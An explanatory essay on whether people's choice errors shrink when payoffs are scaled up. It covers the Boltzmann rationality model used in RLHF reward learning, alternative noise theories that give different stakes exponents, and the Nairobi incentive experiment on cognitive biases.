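# Do people make fewer choice errors when more is at stake, and what the answer means for learning their preferences

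## The question and the standard model of noisy choice

People do not always choose what is best by their own standards. A diner might order a dish they like less than another on the menu, or a borrower might sign the more expensive of two otherwise identical mortgages. Economists and psychologists have long studied how often people make such errors and whether they make fewer when more is at stake. Computer scientists now need the answer too, because many AI systems learn what people want from the choices people make, and these systems need an assumption about how often those choices are wrong.

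Does someone choosing a mortgage make fewer errors than someone choosing a sandwich? Either answer seems plausible. In *Behavioral Economics*, the economist Richard Thaler (2016) grants that people pay more attention to buying a car than to ordering lunch, but he points out that large decisions are rare. A household buys milk twice a week and soon learns how much it needs, but it buys few cars and fewer homes, and gets one attempt at saving for retirement. Large decisions also tend to be harder, since a savings rate is more difficult to work out than the number of eggs to buy.

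The dispute goes back to the 1980s, when some economists objected to laboratory demonstrations of irrational choice because the subjects had nothing at stake. They argued that people would choose sensibly if the stakes were higher. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised payments 100-fold, to more than a month's income, and found that participants spent 40% longer on their answers but did barely better.

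### Three things called stakes

Choosing a mortgage differs from choosing a sandwich in difficulty, familiarity and available advice, as well as in the amount of money involved. To isolate the effect of money, an experimenter can keep the problem the same and multiply every payoff by the same number, so that a choice between $10 and $8 becomes a choice between $1,000 and $800. The ratio between the payoffs and the difficulty of comparing them stay the same, and only the incentive to choose carefully increases. From here on, "stakes" means this common factor, written s, unless another sense is stated.

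Some studies instead vary the gap, the difference in true value between the better and the worse option. Cutting the $8 option to $1 while keeping the other at $10 widens the gap from $2 to $9. That changes the problem itself, because larger differences are easier to see. People judge that 9 exceeds 2 faster and more reliably than that 6 exceeds 5, even when no money depends on the answer. Fewer errors at wider gaps therefore show that people can tell very unequal options apart, but not whether they would do better on an unchanged problem if they were paid more. The effects of gap and stakes are easy to confuse because multiplying all payoffs also widens the gap, from $2 to $200 if $10 and $8 are multiplied by 100.

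The word can also refer to consequences for someone other than the chooser. Suppose a company pays a worker a flat fee to compare two chatbot answers to a medical question. The worker earns the same fee whichever answer the system learns to give, even though a patient's health may depend on it. Economists call this moral hazard, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to annotators, who can supply careless labels without bearing the full consequences.

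Some evidence suggests that people choose differently on others' behalf. In *Cognitive effort for self, strangers, and charities*, Depow, Lin and Inzlicht (2022) had students choose repeatedly between an easier mental task with a fixed reward and a harder one that paid more. The money went to the student, to a charity the student cared about or, in one of the two studies, to an unknown fellow student. Participants chose the harder task less often for the charity than for themselves, and least often for the stranger. Their choices were also less consistent when the money went to someone else. In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, decision times varied less with the size of the reward when another person would receive it. Evidence that people slow down and concentrate when their own pay rises may therefore be a poor guide to how they judge when a stranger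 bears the risk.

### Errors, noise and bias

People make a choice error when they choose an option that is worse by their own values or by a known correct answer. Outsiders can seldom observe a person's values directly. If someone orders a cheese sandwich, an observer cannot tell whether they like cheese or ordered it by mistake. Many experiments therefore use problems with a provably correct answer.

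Noise is random error that favours no particular wrong option, so it tends to cancel out over many choices. Systematic bias pushes people towards a particular wrong option, so it remains however many choices an observer collects. Thaler's example is that most people think gun homicides outnumber gun suicides in the United States, when suicides are nearly twice as common. Averaging a thousand such guesses would reduce the noise but leave the bias.

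He also describes an experiment in which bias led most subjects to choose the worse pair of options. Subjects faced two decisions together. In one, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better by $10 whatever happens. When the experimenters did the addition for them, every subject picked the better pair. If noise had been the only source of error, the better pair would have been more popular than the worse one in both versions.

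### Learning a reward function from choices

Reward learning means inferring a reward function from what people choose, compare or demonstrate. A reward function gives each outcome a number according to how much people want it. The best-known use of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. Developers start with a language model trained to imitate good answers. They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, since comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They then fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

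In one comparison from their survey, two systems were asked who is president of South Africa. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The reward model receives only this preference, not a score for either response, and must estimate from many such comparisons how good each response is.

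Those verdicts conflict. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites a project in which labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time after a screening procedure. Not all of that disagreement is error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that labels are judgments people make under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable people may differ. Either way, a learner that treated every label as infallible would immediately run into contradictions, so it needs a model of how choices depart from reward.

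The same need arises well beyond comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of behaviour can be treated as choices from a set of options, sometimes ones the person doesn't think of as choices. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so their action reveals a preference for stopping it. A learner's assumptions about errors affect how it interprets all these behaviours.

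### The Boltzmann model

Nearly all of this work uses the same assumption. Under the Boltzmann model, a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). With two options, the probability of choosing the better one is

P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

The rationality parameter β measures how strongly choices follow reward. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity, errors disappear. Economists call the formula the logit model, and statisticians call its two-option case the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model remains the usual basis for reward models in 2026, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

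Kaufmann and colleagues describe one way to derive the Boltzmann formula. Each option has a true value, but the chooser perceives that value with random noise added and picks the option that looks best at that moment. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Boltzmann formula. The chooser makes an error when the noise boosts the worse option, relative to the better one, by more than the difference in their true values. A large β corresponds to little noise.

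If all payoffs are multiplied by ten, the gap grows tenfold but the disturbances stay the same size, so they almost never reverse it. Everything the model implies about stakes follows from the assumption that the disturbances don't grow with the payoffs, which rival theories of noise drop. With β = 1, the formula gives the following.

| Gap | Error rate | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.27 |
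| 2 | 11.9% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| 10 | about 0.005% | 0.0005 |

A fixed β thus predicts that the error rate falls very steeply as stakes rise, without a separate effect of incentives. Past a certain point, the model even implies that people lose less on average from errors in big decisions than in small ones, because the error rate falls faster than the loss from each error grows.

The sandwich and mortgage examples show how strong this claim is. Suppose a person choosing between two sandwiches, one worth $1 more to them than the other, picks the worse one 26.9% of the time. Then β is 1 per dollar. With the same β, the chance of picking the worse of two mortgages $100 apart in value is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the model predicts that essentially no borrower has ever made that mistake. A defender of the model can reply that β per dollar is lower for mortgages. That may well be true, but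 then β is no longer fixed.

Researchers have rarely tried to measure β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work mostly left it out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or picked a value by rule of thumb and used it for every type of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also describes a fixed β as the standard approach. One influential early system allowed for lapses, which are choices people make at random whatever the options are worth. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, its designers assumed that labellers answer at random one time in ten, which keeps the error rate at 5% or above however much the options differ in value.

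The model also has a more abstract justification, which is mainly of historical interest. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces such arguments back to work on maximum entropy in 2008. In the version by Jeon and colleagues, the chooser is a satisficer, someone who settles for good enough and on average falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that average shortfall. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most random one, because any other would build in extra assumptions, and this is the Boltzmann pattern. The shortfall determines β, with a larger ε giving a smaller β.

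This derivation supports the shape of the formula for a single set of options. It gives no reason to keep β fixed when the payoffs change, because it takes the tolerated loss, ε, as given. With a gap of 1 and β = 1, the chooser errs 26.9% of the time and loses 0.27 on average. Suppose the payoffs are then multiplied by ten. If the tolerated loss also grows tenfold, the error rate stays at 26.9% and β drops to 0.1. If the tolerated loss stays at 0.27, the error rate falls to 2.7% and β to about 0.36. For β to remain at 1, the tolerated loss would have to shrink roughly 590-fold. People might behave like that, but satisficing alone gives no reason to expect it.

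### What choices can reveal

The formula contains β and the gap only as a product, so an error rate of 11.9% fits a gap of 2 with β = 1, a gap of 1 with β = 2, and a gap of 20 with β = 0.1 equally well. No number of choices can separate these explanations without outside information. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025), which infers payoffs from how people play competitive games, describes the same ambiguity between a very rational player with little at stake and an erratic player with a lot at stake.

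This often does no harm. If β is the same across all the choices in a dataset, setting it to 1 only fixes the unit of reward, so that people choose the worse of two options 26.9% of the time when the options differ by one unit. The ranking of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. Virk and colleagues tested this in simulations where their method assumed an overall reward size up to ten times too large or too small. The method still recovered the relative importance of the features that made up the payoffs.

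If β differs between choices, a learner that assumes a single β treats every change in noise as a change in reward. The study by Depow and colleagues shows how hard the two are to distinguish. They modelled the value of a task as reward × (1 − d × effort), where d is a discount rate for effort, and estimated a higher d and a lower β when participants worked for others. People may choose more noisily on a stranger's behalf, or they may value the stranger's reward less. If a credit earned for a stranger matters half as much to the participant as a credit of their own, while the effort is equally unpleasant, fitting the formula would give double the discount rate and half the β with no change in noise. Both differences are in the direction the study found, so its estimates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

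Outside information can resolve this ambiguity. Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β by giving people a reward function, asking them to give feedback as if it were their own, and estimating β from how often their answers departed from it. Five answers for each of four known reward functions were enough to improve the learner's later inferences about unknown rewards. A β estimated this way describes how carefully people choose when little depends on the answer. Using it to interpret a choice of mortgage or a judgment about medical advice assumes that β stays the same as the stakes rise.

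## What theories of choice predict when payoffs are scaled up

Applying a β measured on small decisions to large ones requires knowing how errors change when every payoff grows by the same factor. Some theories of choice imply that errors nearly vanish, others that they stay exactly as common, and a few that they increase. The stakes exponent k puts these predictions on one scale.

### The stakes exponent

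The odds of a correct choice are the chance of choosing correctly divided by the chance of an error. If someone errs 26.9% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is 1. Log-odds of zero mean guessing, and higher log-odds mean fewer errors. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds equal β × the gap. The stakes exponent describes how they change when all payoffs grow by a factor s:

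log-odds at stakes s = (log-odds at s = 1) × s^k

The gap also grows by the factor s, so an equivalent rule for the rationality parameter is

β(s) = β₀ × s^(k − 1)

where β₀ is its value at s = 1. When k is 1, β stays fixed, as the standard model assumes. When k is 0, β falls in exact proportion to the payoffs and the error rate never changes. The table shows what follows for someone who errs 26.9% of the time when the gap is 1, and so loses 0.27 per choice on average.

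| k | Error rate at s = 10 | Error rate at s = 100 | β at s = 10 | Average loss per choice at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.005% | effectively zero | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | about 0.005% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| −0.25 | 36% | 42% | 0.056 | 3.6 |

With k = 0.5, a tenfold increase in stakes cuts errors by more than four-fifths, even though β falls by two-thirds. A lower β at high stakes therefore means that people's accuracy has improved by less than a fixed β would predict, not that they have become careless.

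An experimenter can estimate k from error rates at two levels of stakes. The estimate is the log of the ratio of the log-odds of a correct choice, divided by the log of the ratio of the stakes. If errors fall from 30% to 20% when payoffs rise tenfold, the log-odds rise from 0.85 to 1.39, and k is log(1.39/0.85) / log(10), or about 0.21. Many theories don't predict an exact power law, so for them k depends on the range of stakes.

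### Noise of a fixed size

The standard derivation of the Boltzmann formula assumes disturbances of a fixed size and gives k = 1. That exact value depends on the disturbances following a Gumbel distribution. If they follow a normal distribution of fixed size instead, errors disappear even faster as s rises. Someone who errs 26.9% of the time at s = 1 would then err less than once in two billion choices at s = 10.

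Reward may not be proportional to money. Suppose someone values sums at their square root, so that $100 is worth 10 and $64 is worth 8. Multiplying both sums by 100 raises these values to 100 and 80, so the gap grows only tenfold. With fixed noise, this person has a k of 1 with respect to value but 0.5 with respect to money. If they valued money logarithmically, the gap would not grow at all and k with respect to money would be 0. An error rate that stays flat as payments rise is therefore compatible with a constant β if the value of each extra dollar falls fast enough. Such a fast decline is hard to believe for small payments, since a person with $50,000 in savings has little reason to care much less about the tenth dollar than the first.

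Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, proves that a choice rule based only on the options' expected payoffs cannot be unaffected both by multiplying all payoffs by the same factor and by adding the same sum to them, as long as raising an option's payoff makes people more likely to choose it. For example, suppose that adding the same sum to both options never changes how someone chooses. Multiplying $10 and $8 by ten gives $100 and $80, and subtracting $72 from both leaves $28 and $8. The person must therefore choose between $100 and $80 as they would between $28 and $8. Since raising only the better payoff from $10 to $28 makes them more likely to pick it, they must err less than they did between $10 and $8.

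Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the Luce ratio rule, an old rule from psychology under which people choose each option with probability proportional to its payoff. They pick $10 over $8 with probability 10/18, or 55.6%, and $1,000 over $800 equally often, so k is 0. But adding the same amount to every payoff changes the probabilities. If someone promises them an extra $100 whichever option they pick, the probability of choosing the $10 option over the $8 one drops to 50.5%. The rule also breaks down when payoffs are negative. Economists mostly prefer the logit formula, which avoids both problems but predicts a strong response to scale.

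*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended noisy choice to games, where each player's payoff depends on what the others do. In a quantal response equilibrium, players favour actions with higher expected payoffs but sometimes pick worse ones, and they correctly anticipate how often the others will choose each action. The usual version applies the logit formula with a fixed precision, which plays the role of β, so each player's response to a given gap in expected payoffs has k = 1.

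In games, higher stakes also change the gap in expected payoff between a player's options. Friedman analyses a game in which Row picks Up or Down and Column picks Left or Right. Row earns 4 from Up and Left and 1 from Down and Right. Column earns 1 from each of the other two combinations. All other payoffs are zero. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left a fifth of the time. With a precision of 1, the logit version predicts 72% Up and 39% Left. If all payoffs rise tenfold, it predicts 57% and 21%, much closer to the Nash equilibrium.

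Up is the better action for Row in both cases, but Row chooses it less often at the higher stakes because Column now plays Left so rarely that Up has almost no advantage. Anyone measuring k in a game therefore has to hold the opponent's behaviour fixed, or at least account for its effect on the gap. Friedman notes that choices in experiments are often much less sensitive to scale than the logit version predicts.

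### Information at a price

In fixed-noise models, people become more accurate at higher stakes without trying any harder. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive the same formula by assuming instead that a person decides how carefully to study the options. The person begins with beliefs about what each option might be worth, and learning more lowers their payoff by λ times the expected reduction in entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. One interpretation is that the person asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which lowers the payoff by the same amount.

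Matějka and McKay prove that someone who studies the options optimally chooses option i with probability

P(i) = P⁰ᵢ × exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ × exp(vⱼ/λ)

Here vᵢ is the option's true payoff, and P⁰ᵢ is the person's average probability of choosing it across all the situations they consider possible. If nothing distinguishes the options in advance, these weights are equal and cancel, leaving the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. Only the ratio of payoffs to λ matters, so multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing λ, the unit cost of information, by ten. If λ doesn't change, k is exactly 1.

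The errors disappear so quickly because the cost of becoming certain is finite. If two options are equally likely to be the better one and λ is 1, learning which is better costs 0.69, in the same units as the payoffs. When an error lowers the payoff by 1, the person acquires about 16% of the information needed for certainty and errs 26.9% of the time. When an error lowers the payoff by 10, the cost of certainty is small by comparison, and the person acquires 99.9% of that information.

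This result assumes that people can always take in more information if they are willing to make the effort. Matějka and McKay contrast their model with an earlier version by the economist Christopher Sims, in which a person can process only a fixed amount of information. Multiplying all payoffs by ten doesn't change the best use of a fixed capacity, so the person chooses exactly as before and k is 0. The two models use the same measure of information, but they make opposite predictions about stakes because only Matějka and McKay's lets people increase their attention.

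Errors from rational inattention can also favour the option that looked better beforehand. Suppose option A is better with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, the better option is worth 1 more in either case, and λ is 1. The person still errs 26.9% of the time overall, but they wrongly choose A in 84% of the cases where B is better and wrongly choose B in only 2.6% of the cases where A is better. An observer who assumed the errors were pure noise would conclude that the person preferred A even when B was worth more to them. At ten times the stakes, the person would wrongly choose A in only about 0.01% of the cases where B is better, so higher stakes would nearly eliminate this bias as well as the noise.

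Rational inattention and quantal response equilibrium both allow behaviour to approach the error-free benchmark as stakes rise, so observing this pattern can't show which theory is right. In *Rational Inattention in the Infield*, Bhattacharya and Howard (2020) use baseball to test a different prediction of rational inattention. If fastballs were much better than other pitches on average, a rationally inattentive pitcher would throw only fastballs to avoid the effort of studying each situation. Pitchers who mix pitches should therefore earn roughly equal average payoffs from each type of pitch.

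### Noise that grows with the payoffs

The size of the noise may depend on the payoffs. According to Weber's law, a finding from perception research, the smallest difference people can notice is a roughly constant fraction of what they are comparing. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 would need a difference of about 20 grams at a kilogram. If people perceive money in the same way, $1,000 is no easier to tell from $800 than $10 is from $8, and k is 0.

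The range of things being compared may matter too. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, cites experiments from the 1950s in which people confused the same musical tones more often when those tones came from a wider range. He built this pattern into a model of choice between lotteries, which he called contextual utility. The chance of choosing one lottery over another depends on

(difference in the lotteries' values) / (value of the best possible outcome − value of the worst)

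Suppose someone who cares only about average winnings must choose between $50 for certain and an even chance of $120 or nothing. The average winnings differ by $10 and the outcomes span $120, a ratio of one-twelfth. Multiplying every payoff by ten gives $100 over $1,200, which is the same ratio, so contextual utility predicts that the person will choose the risky lottery exactly as often as before. Wilcox shows that this also holds for risk-averse people whose value for money follows a power function, because the common factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Contextual utility can make the same predictions at every scale without the flaws of the ratio rule because its noise depends on the lotteries' extreme outcomes as well as their average values.

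Wilcox was trying to solve a problem with risk aversion. For a very cautious person, the value of money can level off so quickly that all large sums seem nearly equal. A model with fixed noise then predicts that this person will choose between safe and risky lotteries almost at random, when they should strongly favour the safe one. Dividing by the range corrects this and, as a side effect, makes the predictions independent of scale.

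Efficient coding is one reason noise might adapt. The nervous system represents values with limited precision, so it should devote that precision to the values it usually encounters. A scale suited to prices between $1 and $10 would have to become coarser to cover prices up to $1,000. Unlike contextual utility, which uses the range within a single pair of lotteries, efficient coding uses the range a person has come to expect.

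Suppose a volunteer spends one week choosing between small sums and another week choosing between sums a hundred times larger. Once their perception has adapted to each week's range, they should make about as many errors in both weeks, giving a k near 0. If the experimenter instead mixes the small and large choices together, one coarse scale has to cover them all. The volunteer should then make far fewer errors on the large choices than on the small ones, giving a k closer to 1. A first-time borrower has rarely dealt with sums as large as a mortgage, so it is also unclear which range they would use.

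Errors about facts can also persist when payoffs are scaled up. In Friedman's game, Row should play Up whenever the chance that Column plays Left exceeds one-fifth, whether the payoffs are 4 and 1 or 400 and 100. If Row always picks the best action given a mistaken estimate of that chance, scaling up the payoffs changes neither the threshold nor the mistake. Friedman calls his model of such mistakes noisy belief equilibrium and shows that multiplying all payoffs by a common factor does not change the equilibrium.

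Stakes can still matter if they lead Row to think harder about what Column will do. *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour* (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, 2020) uses this possibility to distinguish between the theories. If people only make slips that depend on payoffs, raising a player's own payoffs should change their choices but not their beliefs about an opponent whose behaviour stays the same. If reasoning takes effort, raising those payoffs should change both, and beliefs should also respond to the opponent's incentives.

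### Paying for care

Many laboratory errors cost very little, so subjects may have had no good reason to avoid them. *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (Harrison, 1989) made this argument about auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Subjects had bid more than a simple theory predicted, and other economists took this as evidence against the theory. Harrison proposed measuring departures from the theory by the expected earnings subjects gave up, and on that measure he found the evidence too weak to reject the theory.

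An error can look large but cost almost nothing. Suppose four people bid for an object, and each one's private value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $10. If they care only about average earnings, each should bid three-quarters of their value, so a bidder with a value of $5 should bid $3.75. Bidding $4.25 instead is 13% too high, but it costs only two cents on average, because winning more often makes up for most of the lower profit per win.

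Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in their reply to *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that Harrison had looked only at median losses. The median bidder has little chance of winning, so almost any bid costs them little, and the median can stay small even when a few bidders lose a lot. In one series of auctions, profits averaged $22.48 per experiment, compared with $48.42 if subjects had followed the simple theory. They thought risk aversion was a better explanation, since cautious bidders have good reason to bid high to improve their chance of winning.

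They also found a gap in the argument. Someone who cares only about money will take even an extra cent, so low losses can explain errors only if people also care about something else, such as the effort of deciding. Smith and Walker developed this idea in 1993. According to Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, the economist John Hey later drew on Smith and Walker's view that people choose how much error to allow by weighing the gain from further thought against the effort it takes.

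A small model shows what this implies for k. A person chooses between an option worth s and one worth nothing. Before choosing, they decide how much precision b to apply, and each unit of precision costs c. Their chance of being right is σ(b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b)), so b is also their log-odds of a correct choice. They pick the b that maximises

s × σ(b) − c × b

A little more precision raises the chance of being right at the rate e × (1 − e), where e is the error rate. The person therefore keeps adding precision until the extra gain equals the extra cost:

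s × e × (1 − e) = c

When errors are rare, 1 − e is close to 1, so the error rate is roughly c/s. The exact solution for c = 0.1 follows.

| Stakes s | Precision b | Error rate | Average loss from errors | β per unit of reward (b/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 0 | 50% | half of s | 0 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 11.3% | 0.11 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 4.58 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.07 |

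As stakes rise from 1 to 100, the person's precision more than triples and they make about a hundredth as many errors. But β, measured per unit of reward, falls by about 97%, because precision grows much more slowly than the payoffs. A learner that assumes a fixed β would be badly wrong about this person, even though they respond sensibly to incentives.

No single k describes them either. k is 0.35 between stakes of 1 and 10, and 0.18 between 10 and 100. At very low stakes thinking isn't worth the trouble, so the person guesses. Just above the stakes at which thinking becomes worthwhile, k can exceed 1. The average loss from errors, however, soon settles near c, which is one reason a satisficer might tolerate about the same loss in decisions of very different sizes.

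Rational inattention also assumes that accuracy is costly, but it gives a k of 1 at every level of stakes. The results differ because the two models assign different costs to removing the last few errors. In the model with a constant price for precision, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% costs 0.23, and cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% costs another 0.23. Under Shannon's measure with λ = 1, the same two steps cost only 0.048 and 0.007, so getting close to perfect accuracy adds very little cost.

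Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the task. If every rereading of a contract takes an hour and catches half of the remaining mistakes, each halving of the error rate takes the same effort, as in the constant-price model. If a single phone call can settle the matter, Shannon's measure seems a better fit, because under that measure certainty takes only limited effort. *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020) extends this approach to games by letting each player choose a level of precision, with more precision requiring more effort. Ordinary quantal response equilibrium, in which precision is fixed, is a limiting case.

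Some noise may remain however hard people try. Belzil and Jagelka assume that a person who makes enough effort chooses the option they prefer at that moment, and that anyone else picks at random. But momentary preferences fluctuate, perhaps because people don't fully know their own tastes. Suppose these fluctuations make people prefer the wrong option 10% of the time. Someone who makes enough effort in half of their choices errs 30% of the time, and someone who always makes enough effort still errs 10% of the time.

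Higher stakes could eliminate the random picks but not this remainder. In Belzil and Jagelka's model, the fluctuations affect a person's aversion to risk, and multiplying all payoffs by a common factor doesn't change the degree of risk aversion at which two lotteries seem equally good. When they fit the model to data, they measure stakes by the percentage difference between the lotteries' expected payoffs, which scaling doesn't change either. Their estimates of how effort responds to stakes therefore don't directly measure k.

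### When effort does not help

Effort reduces errors only if people know how to solve the problem. A borrower who doesn't understand compound interest may study two loan offers all evening and still choose the more expensive one. A lack of skill would explain why participants in Enke and colleagues' study spent longer on their answers with more at stake but hardly improved. We therefore can't conclude from response times alone that higher stakes make people more accurate.

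People may also apply a fixed rule whatever the payoffs, such as always buying the middle-priced option, whether they are choosing wine or a washing machine. Some models of games assume that each player thinks a set number of steps ahead, for example by choosing the best reply to someone who plays at random. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves point out that scaling up all payoffs has no effect in such models, since the best reply stays the same.

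A group that includes some people of this kind can give a misleading k. Suppose 20% of people follow a rule that always picks the wrong option, while the rest fit the Boltzmann model with β = 1. With a gap of 1, the group errs 41.5% of the time. At ten times the stakes it errs 20% of the time, which implies a k of about 0.6. Raising the stakes further doesn't change the error rate, because only the rule-followers still make errors. Someone who extrapolated the initial improvement would wrongly predict almost no errors at 100 times the stakes.

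The exponent also describes systematic bias poorly. If most people choose the wrong option, their log-odds of a correct choice are negative, and a positive k makes those log-odds more negative as stakes rise. That would fit people who apply a mistaken method more diligently when stakes are higher, but it can't describe people who look for and find the right method because of the higher stakes, since their log-odds would have to change from negative to positive.

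Higher stakes can even make people worse at tasks they know how to do, an effect known as choking under pressure. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves caution that this sometimes happens when incentives are very high or unfamiliar. Worry may take up attention that the task requires, or people may start to monitor movements and routines that work better without conscious control. In the costly-effort model, people under pressure would get less precision from the same effort. If pressure harms performance only beyond some point, accuracy first rises with stakes and then falls, so a positive k measured with small payments could have the wrong sign for the largest decisions.

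## Experiments on reasoning problems with a known answer

Puzzles with a provably correct answer allow a clean test of how stakes affect errors. If an experimenter pays a bonus only for the right answer, that answer is the best option for everyone who wants the money, whatever the size of the bonus.

### The Nairobi experiment

Enke and colleagues ran such a test in 2019 with 1,236 students in Nairobi. A right answer could earn some participants 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30, and others 13,000 shillings, about $130. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median participant's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. Adjusted for local prices, the two bonuses were worth about $23.50 and $2,350 in the United States. The researchers used a laboratory that strictly forbids deceiving participants, since people who doubt they will be paid have no reason to try harder for the money.

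They chose four well-documented biases. Two questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have an obvious answer that is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people think of 10, which would make the bat 110 and the pair 120. In the other, 5 nurses take 5 minutes to measure the blood pressure of 5 patients, and the question is how long 10 nurses would take with 10 patients. The answer is 5 minutes, but 10 again comes to mind.

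Base-rate neglect means paying too little attention to how common something is. In one question, 1% of 40-year-old women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Participants had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 of the 10 with cancer and 95 of the 990 without it test positive, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. Most people guess far higher. An easier version gave the same facts as counts of women, with a diagram. Participants earned the bonus if they came within 2 percentage points of the answer, and the researchers counted anything within 5 points as correct.

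The card-selection task tests whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule false. Four cards showed 3, 8, green and brown, and a friend claimed that every card with an even number was green on the other side. Participants had to turn over only the cards that could expose a lie, the 8 and the brown card. Many people turn over the green card, although nothing on its back could contradict the friend. The easier version put participants in charge of a bar with a minimum drinking age of 18. The cards showed beer, soda, 16 years old and 25 years old, and participants needed to check the beer and the 16-year-old.

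Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. The last digit of each participant's phone number determined whether they started from a number around 20 or one around 80. They said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than this number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, then gave their own estimate.

Each participant first answered two questions on one of the four biases for a fixed fee, without knowing that a bonus would follow. They then answered two questions on a second bias, with a bonus of 130 or 13,000 shillings for a correct answer to a randomly drawn question. Enke and colleagues randomly assigned sessions to the smaller or larger bonus, so a difference between those groups is good evidence that money had an effect. They did not randomise the comparison with no bonus. The questions without a bonus always came first, so practice or tiredness could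 also explain why people did better or worse on them.

### More time, few extra right answers

The 130-shilling bonus barely changed how long people spent on each question. The 13,000-shilling bonus raised response times by 39% over the smaller one, or about 72 seconds per question. The next table compares this extra time with the change in accuracy for the five tasks with right and wrong answers. Its fourth column gives the largest improvement within the 95% confidence interval.

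| Task | Correct with small bonus | Change with large bonus | Largest gain within 95% limits | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 38% | +10 points | 18 points | 35% |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | −3 points | 4 points | 47% |
| Base rates, as counts | 25% | +8 points | 18 points | 52% |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 19% | −5 points | 3 points | 30% |
| Cards, drinking age | 59% | +3 points | 14 points | 28% |

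Only the improvement on the reflection test was statistically significant. The evidence against a useful effect is strong for the abstract versions of the base-rate and card problems, where the upper end of the interval is only 3 or 4 points. It is weaker for the easier versions. The data do not rule out an 18-point gain on the base-rate problem with counts, which would be substantial. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that money would help with the reflection test, anchoring and the easier versions, but not with the abstract ones. The estimates tend to match these predictions, except for anchoring.

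On the anchoring questions, an anchor of 80 instead of 20 raised the average estimate by about 29 with the small bonus and 30 with the large one. Given sampling error, the large bonus could have reduced the anchor's effect somewhat, but by less than a third even at the favourable end of the 95% interval.

Enke and colleagues showed the results without a bonus to 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students trained in experimental economics, and asked them to forecast accuracy with bonuses. On average, they predicted that accuracy would rise by 25% with a small bonus and by another 25% with a bonus a hundred times larger. For a task that 40% of people solve without a bonus, accuracy would rise to 50% and then to about 63%. The forecasters correctly expected some errors to remain, but their average forecast was too high for every task.

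The extra effort achieved little. Among people with the same bonus, those who spent an additional minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. This comparison may understate the value of time, because people tend to take longer over problems they find hard. Still, the researchers argue convincingly that these problems require the right way of looking at them, and that someone without it can spend several more minutes repeating the same mistake. The reflection test is an exception because the obvious answer is easy to check. Anyone who adds 10 and 110 can see that the total is wrong, but there is no similarly quick way to check an answer of 80% to the cancer question.

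Participants also had little idea that they were wrong. Their average confidence on the card problems was 6.2 on a scale that went up to 7, although only 14% of answers to the abstract version were correct across all pay levels. Confidence barely changed with the bonus. If people weigh the expected benefit of further thought against the effort it takes, someone who feels sure of an answer will expect almost no benefit from reconsidering it, even when a month's income is at stake.

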